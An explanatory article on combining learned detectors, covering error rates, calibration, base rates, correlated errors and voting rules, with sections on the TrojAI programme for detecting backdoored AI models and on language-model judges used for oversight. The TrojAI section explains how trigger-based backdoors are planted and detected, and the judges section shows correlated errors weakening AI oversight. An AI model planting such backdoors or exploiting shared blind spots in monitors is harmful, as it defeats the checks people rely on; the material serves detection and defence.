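# Combining learned detectors that fail in different ways

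## What detectors report and how several are combined

In machine learning, a detector is a model trained to predict whether its input has some property, for example whether a photograph came from an image generator or whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Detectors that different teams built on different data tend to make somewhat different mistakes. An ensemble runs several detectors, called its members, on the same input, and a combiner turns their outputs into one decision. The combiner may be a simple rule, such as a majority vote, or another trained model. People combine detectors in the hope that the members are complementary, meaning that one tends to be right on the inputs that another gets wrong.

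In media detection, for example, the detector takes an input such as an image and estimates whether a generator made it. In TrojAI, a US government research programme that began in 2020, the input is an AI model, and the detector estimates whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors return a score rather than a yes or no. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the property is more likely to be present. NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), the rulebook for an image-detection test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires a score for every image and a cutoff, or threshold. The detector flags anything that scores above the cutoff.

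Once a threshold is set, every input falls into one of four categories. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an imaginary detector of AI-written essays applied to 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by an AI.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 95 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many essays of each kind there are. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

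False-positive rates vary widely between detectors. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, fine-tuned a set of published image detectors on the same training images and then applied the usual threshold of 0.5. DMID, AIDE and LASTED each flagged fewer than 1% of real images, while MaskSim flagged 41 to 43% and Effort 52 to 59%. The rate also depends on the photographs tested. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Effort wrongly flagged 13.6% of the photographs in one benchmark and 97.8% in another, and the rate for another detector, CO-SPY, ranged from 2.5% to 42.8%. A false-positive rate therefore describes a detector's performance on a particular collection of real images, and it is not very informative unless that collection is named.

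AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate as the threshold varies, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters. Halving all of a detector's scores would leave its AUC unchanged but might completely change its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. On the hardest images in REALIS, for example, LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but a recall of 12%, because, as Gushchin and colleagues explain, it scored almost all images, real and generated, below 0.5. Lowering the threshold would recover much of the missing recall, but picking the new threshold takes labelled examples.

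Cross-entropy loss treats the score as a probability. The penalty for each input is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A score of 0.9 on a positive case gives a penalty of 0.11. On a negative case, the penalty is 2.30 for a score of 0.9, 4.61 for 0.99, and infinite for exactly 1. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is a useful baseline for having learned nothing. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, is gentler because the penalty for a single answer cannot exceed 1.

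Low cross-entropy requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the inputs scored 0.8 should be true cases. Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector can rank every input correctly with scores that are useless as probabilities. It can also be perfectly calibrated by giving every input the same score, equal to the overall share of true cases, but it then can't distinguish true cases from the rest.

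Detectors tend to lose calibration when the data change, which is known as distribution shift. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, argue that image detectors learn the surface artifacts of the generators they trained on and treat images without those artifacts as real. Scores for images from a new generator therefore fall together, and 0.5 is no longer the best threshold. They correct this by shifting all the scores by one constant (on the logarithmic scale that the detector uses internally), which they estimate from a small sample of the new data. This assumes that the shift is roughly the same for every generated image and that scores for real images don't change. The REALIS figures fit the second assumption for new generators, because average recall fell from 72% on the validation images to 45% on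 the hardest set while the average false-positive rate stayed at 16%. They fit it badly for images that have been recompressed, blurred or similarly processed, where Gushchin and colleagues attribute most of the damage to extra false alarms on real images.

### When true cases are rare

For a teacher holding a flagged essay, the share of alarms that are correct matters more than either rate. The table shows that 95 of the 590 flagged essays came from an AI, so an alarm from this detector, with its 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate, is right about 16% of the time. If half the essays had come from an AI, the same detector would have flagged 4,750 of them correctly and 250 human essays wrongly, and 95% of its alarms would have been right. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of true cases in the population, the share of correct alarms is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When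 p is small, most alarms are false unless f is small too.

The value of p varies with the source of the images. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, found synthetic imagery in about 25% of top results on TikTok and 4.9% on Instagram. On X, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) put the share at 12.33% of images in posts about the 2024 US election. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures from March 2023 and classed 0.052% as generated. Using these shares and the imaginary detector's error rates in the formula, 86% of its alarms would be right on TikTok, 73% on X, 49% on Instagram and 1% on the Twitter profile pictures.

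Security engineers faced this problem long before image generators existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that a system for detecting computer break-ins is limited more by its false-alarm rate than by its ability to spot attacks. The rate can be made low enough by narrowing what the detector covers. Ricker and colleagues estimate that only 1.4% of the pictures they flagged were real, or about 108 mistakes in 15 million pictures, which is fewer than one in 100,000. They achieved this by looking for one kind of fake, faces from a single popular website, and by discarding any picture without a large enough face before running the detector. They could therefore have missed other kinds of generated profile pictures.

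Calibration also fails when AI-generated items are rarer than in the collection used to calibrate the detector. Suppose a detector returns 0.98, and this is a calibrated probability in a collection where half the items are AI-generated. The odds that the item is AI-generated are then 49 to 1. In a population where only 1% of items are AI-generated, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the odds for this item drop to 49 to 99, a probability of 33%. Schnell adds that a displayed "98%" may instead be a percentile or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written.

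### From several scores to one verdict

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe QUORUM, a typical image-detection ensemble. They assembled it from three detectors that other people had built and released. One classifies a picture by its visible content, one uses the features of a large general-purpose vision network, and the third, AIDE, checks the fine noise of small patches for traces of generation. The team chose them for their different methods rather than their individual strength, so that their errors might differ. Even so, separately built detectors often fail together. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which all seven text detectors tested wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 essays by non-native English writers.

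The detectors' outputs must mean the same thing before they can be combined. All three of QUORUM's detectors return numbers between 0 and 1, but one lists its two classes in the opposite order from the others, so code that read the usual position would have reversed all its judgements. Even when the class order matches, scores can be on different scales. LASTED scores nearly all images below 0.5, while Effort scores more than half of real images above it, so a 0.4 from LASTED may well be stronger evidence than a 0.6 from Effort, and a plain average would not account for this.

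The third step is fusion. A combiner can count votes, average the scores, or apply a model trained on the members' outputs, a method called stacking. QUORUM uses stacking, with 100 small decision trees as the combiner. A stacked combiner needs its own labelled examples. Any combiner also needs a policy for abstention, when a member returns no score.

The fused score needs its own threshold because the members' thresholds don't apply to it. It is sensible to choose a false-positive rate that users can accept, set the threshold to match, and measure recall there. For this reason, NIST's measures include recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, though 10% would be far too high for anything like the Twitter pictures.

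The last step is to test the ensemble on holdout data, which are labelled examples not used to build or choose the members or the combiner. Keeping this data separate is harder for an ensemble than for a single detector, because labelled data may be used to pick the members, align their scores, fit the combiner and set the threshold. Testing on examples used for any of these steps will make the ensemble look better than it is.

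Combining separately trained detectors differs from the older and more common practice of training many copies of one model. In bagging, a team trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of one data set and lets the copies vote. In boosting, it trains the copies in sequence, each concentrating on the errors of those before it. The team controls how all the copies are trained, and their scores are usually on the same scale. Bagging is good at averaging out chance errors from a particular training run, but it does much less about a blind spot that comes from the data or the design, because every copy shares it. A team that combines separately trained detectors has a better chance of covering blind spots, but it must work with scales and faults it did not choose.

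The distinction between the two is not always clear in practice. QUORUM's combiner receives five scores, three of them from different released versions of AIDE. Singh and colleagues count those versions as one detector, for a total of three, because they share a design and the code that prepares the images. The combiner is itself an ensemble of the older kind, made up of 100 boosted trees.

### The TrojAI programme

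The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI program in February 2019. A backdoor, or trojan, is a deliberate alteration that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains the attacker's trigger. In an example from Majurski, Juba and colleagues, an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so a routine accuracy test finds nothing wrong, but a yellow sticker can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Attackers can also edit a model's weights, which are its internal parameters, without touching the training data.

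The TrojAI programme assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot inspect how it was trained. A TrojAI detector therefore takes in the model and returns a probability that it contains a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection strategies that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters and is fast. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computation but remained more effective as models grew. Because the two methods use such different evidence, they are natural candidates for combination.

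The evaluators could grade these detectors because they had built the models themselves. Over the programme they trained 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and put trojans in roughly half. A buyer would presumably meet a far smaller share of trojaned models in practice, so a high share of correct alarms in TrojAI is weak evidence of the share elsewhere. Even with known labels, trojaned and clean models could be hard to distinguish, because a badly trained model that keeps misreading one kind of sign looks much like a sabotaged one. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout.

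In each detection round, NIST released a training set for teams to develop their detectors on and kept the test set on its own servers. Teams submitted packaged software, NIST ran it without an internet connection, and the scores went up on a public leaderboard. Because a team could submit about every 12 hours, it could gradually fit its detector to the quirks of test models it had never seen by keeping changes that raised its score and dropping those that lowered it. NIST also kept a secret holdout set to detect this overfitting. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the NIST team told participants that several of them had met the success criteria on the holdout models too, and concluded that participants had not collectively overfitted the test set.

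These sets were fairly small, and they shrank over time. The image round of June 2020 had 1,000 models for training, 100 for testing and 100 held out. By April 2024, a round on language models had 12 for training, 12 for testing and no holdout set, so one changed verdict moved a detector's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The reduction was partly intentional, because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with few examples.

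TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Many early entries put most models on the correct side of 0.5 but scored badly because their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and teams spent considerable time adjusting them. Some teams clipped the outputs to keep them away from 0 and 1, which limited the penalty for a confident error. The programme later made AUC its main measure. The choice of measure matters when judging whether an ensemble beats its members, because averaging several scores pulls extreme values inwards, much as clipping does, and can lower the cross-entropy without separating trojaned models from clean ones any better. NIST also warned that the leaderboard's cross-entropy figures hold only for the data set in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

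## Why separately trained detectors miss the same cases

The hope that several detectors will do better than one rests on a theorem about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose a jury settles a yes-or-no question by majority, each juror has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the jurors err independently. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability of a right verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the right verdict less likely.

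If three detectors each miss 20% of true cases, and their misses are independent, at least two of them will miss the same case with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, so a majority vote misses 10.4% of true cases. A majority vote of nine such detectors would miss about 2%. With only two, an ensemble that flags whatever either of them flags would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

The theorem assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which means that among true cases, a miss by one detector gives no information about whether the other missed too. Two good detectors can agree on most inputs without violating this assumption, because both are right on those inputs. Detectors built by separate teams working separately generally don't satisfy it, for a reason worked out in the 1980s for ordinary software.

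### Some inputs are hard for everyone

N-version programming was one proposed remedy for programming errors in aircraft and nuclear plants. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how much such a vote helps when the versions sometimes fail together.

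Their model carries over to detectors with a change of words. Imagine all the detectors that competent teams might build for some task. For a true case x, let t(x) be the share of these detectors that would miss it. Building a detector then amounts to drawing one at random from this population. For any particular x, two independent draws both miss with probability t(x)². Averaged over all true cases, the probability that both miss is

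E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t),

where E[t] is the average of t, and so the miss rate of a typical detector, and Var(t) is its variance across cases. The first term is the answer that independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every case is equally hard. So even when the teams have no contact whatsoever, their detectors share more misses than independence predicts, unless difficulty is constant, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

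They illustrated the point with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, not because either influences the other.

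The effect is much bigger when cases differ more in difficulty. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, and a typical detector misses 5% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones.

| True cases | Share of total | One detector misses | Both of two miss | Majority of three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% | 89.6% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% | 18.5% |
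| All, if errors were independent | 100% | 20% | 4% | 10.4% |

Each detector misses 20% of true cases, as in the jury calculation, but two detectors now both miss 13% instead of 4%. The variance of t accounts for the extra 9 points. If the first detector misses a case, there is an 80% chance that the case is hard, and the chance that the second also misses it rises from 20% to 65%.

A majority vote of three detectors hardly improves on a single detector, and adding more makes it worse. Five detectors miss 18.9%, and the figure rises towards 20% as more are added, because most detectors miss a typical hard case, so a large enough vote misses nearly all hard cases. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any larger number. They also proved that if no input causes more than half of the population of versions to fail, a majority vote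 fails no more often, on average, than a single version. But the gain can still be much smaller than it would be if versions failed independently. In an example with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, they needed seventeen versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough under independence.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this literature, points out that difficulty depends on how people build the versions as well as on the input. For example, pictures from a new image generator may be hard for every detector on the market, and the same pictures may become easy a few months later, once teams have added them to their training data.

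The formula also describes an average over the pairs of detectors that teams might build, so two particular detectors could miss entirely different cases. For an existing pair, Littlewood and colleagues give the rate of shared misses as the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance of the misses. Estimating that covariance requires labelled test data, because knowing that the teams worked separately doesn't determine it.

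### Designs with different hard cases

So far both detectors come from one population, with one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this restriction. They supposed that teams follow different development methods, say A and B, so that the same input may be hard under one and easy under the other. The probability that a detector of each kind misses the same case becomes

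E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. Two kinds of detector can be defined as complementary if their covariance is negative, which means that together they miss fewer cases than independent detectors with the same miss rates would.

Continuing the example, suppose design B also misses 80% of its hard cases and 5% of the rest, but its hard cases are a different fifth of the total. Each design still misses 20% of all cases, but only 1.75% are missed by both, compared with 4% under independence and 13% for two detectors of the same design. If half of B's hard cases are also hard for A, the shared misses rise to 7.4%. The pair matches independent detectors only when the overlap falls to a fifth of the hard cases, so two designs can have mostly different hard cases and still share more misses than independent detectors would.

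Detectors that differ only partly are still worth combining. If miss rates are equal, Littlewood and colleagues expect pairs of different designs to outperform pairs of the same design, because two methods are unlikely to have identical difficulty functions. They are sceptical about relying on negative covariance between those functions. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no current way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

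Pairing a detector with one of a less similar design does not always help either. If design B is much less accurate than design A, a pair with one of each can miss more cases than two detectors of design A, even though the two A detectors are more alike. A majority vote can also miss more cases than any single detector in it. Suppose three separate groups of images each make up 10% of true cases, and each of three designs always misses a different two of these groups but catches all other cases. Each detector misses 20% of true cases, but two of the three detectors miss each group, so the vote misses all three groups, or 30%.

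### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The theory left open how large the effect is in practice. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, Airbus was running two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310, and people had proposed doing the same in nuclear reactors.

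Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The sets differed so that this screening would not remove a common fault from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

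Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall.

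Some of these failures came from misconceptions that several students shared. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but missed one of the two ways this can happen. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests, and the cosine fault made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs that made both fail on the same inputs.

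Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, which Avizienis called a "casual programming process", and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

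In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, while a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the published UCLA work. They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier experiment by one of the critics, John Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been unusually hard. Finally, they pointed to a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, whose results also led to independence being rejected. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), including both Knight and Kelly, reported on that line of work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Years later, another of the critics, Michael Lyu,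 still described fault correlation as "a debatable topic" in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

The critics may well be right that a better process leaves fewer faults. That would lower every program's failure rate, but it would not by itself make the remaining failures independent, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their programs. Voting still removed most failures in their data. The average failure rate was 700 in a million for single programs and about 40 in a million for three-program majorities. If the failures had been independent, the rate for majorities would have been roughly 1 in a million. Some three-program majorities were less reliable than some single programs.

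### What learned detectors have in common

Knight and Leveson's students shared a specification and some ways of thinking. Teams that train detectors often share much more. The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that detectors are independent draws for any fixed input, but two detectors that depend on the same data set are not. This adds another term to the chance of a shared miss, on top of Var(t). The term is the variance in miss probability that comes from the choice of data set, averaged over inputs, and like Var(t) it can't be negative.

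The most obvious thing that separately trained detectors share is probably training data. If Yang and colleagues are right that image detectors learn the artifacts of particular generators, two detectors trained on pictures from the same generators will tend to miss images from the same new generator, even if their designs are very different. This overlap in training data is likely because many teams use the same public data sets.

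Many teams also begin with the same pretrained backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on general images or text, and add a small classifier on top. The classifier receives only the backbone's output, so if the backbone represents a fake picture and a real one almost identically, no classifier built on that output can separate them reliably. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of several AI agents, warns that even different foundation models can behave as a monoculture when their developers used similar data and techniques. *Three Ceilings* (2026), citing an audit by Kuai and colleagues, lists among the links between model families shared pretraining text, shared alignment procedures, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs.

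Preprocessing is a less discussed cause of shared misses. Code usually resizes or crops an image before it reaches a detector. If every member of an ensemble shrinks its input in the same way, the shrinking can remove faint noise that might have revealed a fake, and the combiner can't restore it. A fault in shared code can also make several members return no output at the same time.

Labelling by hand is slow, so a team may have an existing detector or a language model label its training examples. The new detector then learns the labelling model's errors as correct answers, so two detectors trained on labels from the same model can miss the same cases. If the team also uses that model to label the test set, the test counts those misses as correct, and the shared error doesn't show up in the results.

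### Language models as judges

Researchers have documented shared misses among image detectors, but much of the recent evidence on correlated errors comes from language models used as judges. A judge acts as a detector when it decides, for example, whether another model's answer is correct or harmful. Developers often run several judges as a panel for the same reason that others combine image detectors.

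Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give about 13%. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer and about 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture. When both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they had different developers and architectures.

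These percentages don't translate directly to yes-or-no detectors. Two such detectors that both get a case wrong always give the same wrong answer, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also showed that correlated errors lead a model grading answers by its own judgment to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

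Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that discounts agreement due to accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The basic measure takes the agreement beyond this chance level and divides it by the most that was possible:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

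Their own version, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In a test with nine judges and 39 models, the judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

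Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so little of the trend can be explained by strong models failing only on the hardest ones. The analysis is correlational, and it is still unclear why the mistakes converge.

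A panel's loss of independence can be expressed as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, this number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. For the detectors in the table above, with a correlation of 0.56, the limit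 is 1.8.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the 1,000 items. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single judge practically matched the panel on this data set and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

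Kohli also tested whether difficulty explained the gap, and found that it accounted for only 7% of it, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. This need not contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, whereas t(x) is the failure rate among the systems that developers might build. Items that people find easy can be hard for language models as a class. For instance, the judges reported contradictions far too often, and this error accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the items where all nine failed. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly appear to fail.

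People also share errors, but less than models do. Using the same formula, Kohli obtained 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators. In a related setting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A surprising outcome shifts everyone's errors in the same direction, so forecasting errors will always correlate somewhat, and the gap between models and people is more informative than the 0.77 itself.

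Larger panels face the same limit. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 judges on the same kind of task and still obtained only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Other measures gave higher estimates. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels based on how closely their spread of answers matched the spread among human annotators. A measure of the variety in their errors gave 4.2 to 6.5, though such variety does not guarantee better verdicts.

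An effective count near two isn't enough to tell whether a panel is worth running, because the formula leaves out how accurate the members are. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations came to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. A panel with about 2.5 effective votes can improve on any one of several equally good judges, but if one judge is clearly better than the rest, a plain vote may dilute that judge's contribution.

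Using a different type of model does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a decision model. In 82 of 83 confident errors by Jev, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. No jury tested in the paper clearly beat its best member on any of seven sets of items.

Average correlations can also hide how often every member of an ensemble is wrong on the same item. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this in a pool of 15 leading models. All 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the items in one test, while a standard statistical model that uses only the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1%. No method that chooses among the members' answers can be right on these items, so their share limits the ensemble's accuracy. The estimate is rough because it comes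 from 16 items out of 480, but the low end of its margin of error is still 1.9%.

Choosing members from different families is the usual advice, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation r, the shared rate is

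p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

which is the covariance equation for two existing detectors in another form. With one way of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell and shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Making detectors more accurate often reduces shared misses more than making their errors less correlated. If two detectors each miss 20% of true cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 9.8% of true cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both miss rates to 15% at the same correlation reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the models' written answers with readings of internal activity. The readings produced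 fewer shared errors, 9.1% against 13.3%, entirely because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Shared misses are hard to find in use because they produce no disagreement to investigate. Gorbett and colleagues found some of them without labels by giving each model a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After they removed the models' general bias towards "yes", this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't catch errors where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. A photograph has no logical opposite, so finding the shared misses of image detectors still takes labelled examples.

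## Voting, averaging and other fixed rules

A fixed rule combines the members' outputs by a formula chosen in advance, so the combiner needs no training. Some rules work on verdicts. Under the "any" rule, the ensemble flags an input if at least one member does. Under the "all" rule, every member must flag it, and under a majority rule, more than half must. Other rules take the mean, maximum or product of the members' scores. *FIBER* (2026), a study of text detectors, uses a plain majority vote of 14 detectors as a baseline and counts a seven-to-seven tie as human-written.

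### Error rates under each rule

Suppose two detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and that their errors are independent on both positive cases and negative ones. The "any" rule misses a positive case only if both detectors miss it, so its recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Its false-positive rate is likewise 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). Under the "all" rule, recall is r₁r₂ and the false-positive rate is f₁f₂. For a majority vote of three independent detectors, each with recall r and false-positive rate f, recall is r³ + 3r²(1 − r), and replacing r with f gives the false-positive rate.

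The table applies these formulas to detectors with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column is the share of alarms that are correct when 1% of items are true cases.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Any of two | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 7% |
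| Majority of three | 89.6% | 0.73% | 56% |
| All of three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 98% |

Flagging an input when any detector flags it raises both recall and the false-positive rate, while flagging it only when all detectors do lowers both. A majority vote of three detectors can raise recall and lower the false-positive rate, and it does so whenever the detectors are independent, their recall is above 50% and their false-positive rate is below 50%.

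The 9% for "any of two" averages alarms raised by both detectors, which are right 72% of the time, with alarms raised by only one, which are right 3% of the time. An ensemble that reports only "flagged" doesn't show which kind of alarm occurred. Each detector that flags an item multiplies the odds that it is a true case by r/f, here 16, and each detector that doesn't flag it multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), here about 0.21. For equally good, independent members, the best rule based on verdicts is therefore "at least k out of n", where k depends on how rare true cases are and how serious each kind of error is, and need not be a majority. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2014) prove in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles* that a majority vote minimises errors if the members are independent within each class and their accuracies meet a further condition. With unequal members, a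 weighted vote can do better.

With the error correlation of 0.36 from the earlier example of shared misses, the "any" rule has a recall of 90% instead of 96%. If false alarms are equally correlated, the harm to the "all" rule is greater. Its recall rises a little, to 70%, but its false-positive rate rises from 0.25% to almost 2%, and the share of its alarms that are correct drops from 72% to 26%. Someone who requires two detectors to agree is relying mainly on their false alarms being independent, which researchers measure much less often than shared misses.

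Whether or not the detectors' errors are independent, flagging an input when any detector flags it gives a false-positive rate at least as high as the highest among the detectors, and flagging it only when all of them do gives a recall no higher than the lowest among them.

### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

The table doesn't show whether combining the detectors was worthwhile, because each rule has a different false-positive rate. Lowering a single detector's threshold can also increase recall, but with more false alarms. A fair comparison would measure the recall of the combining rules and the single detectors at the same false-positive rate.

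Answering it requires an assumption about the single detector's scores, here that those for true cases and for genuine items follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 9.75%, the single detector would then have a recall of 88%, against 96% for "any of two". That is a gain of 8 points, half of what the table suggests. At a false-positive rate of 0.25%, it would have a recall of 37%, against 64% for "both of two", so the rule that seems to lose 16 points of recall in fact gains 27. With the correlation of 0.36, the gains shrink to about 4 points for "any of two" and 3 for "both of two".

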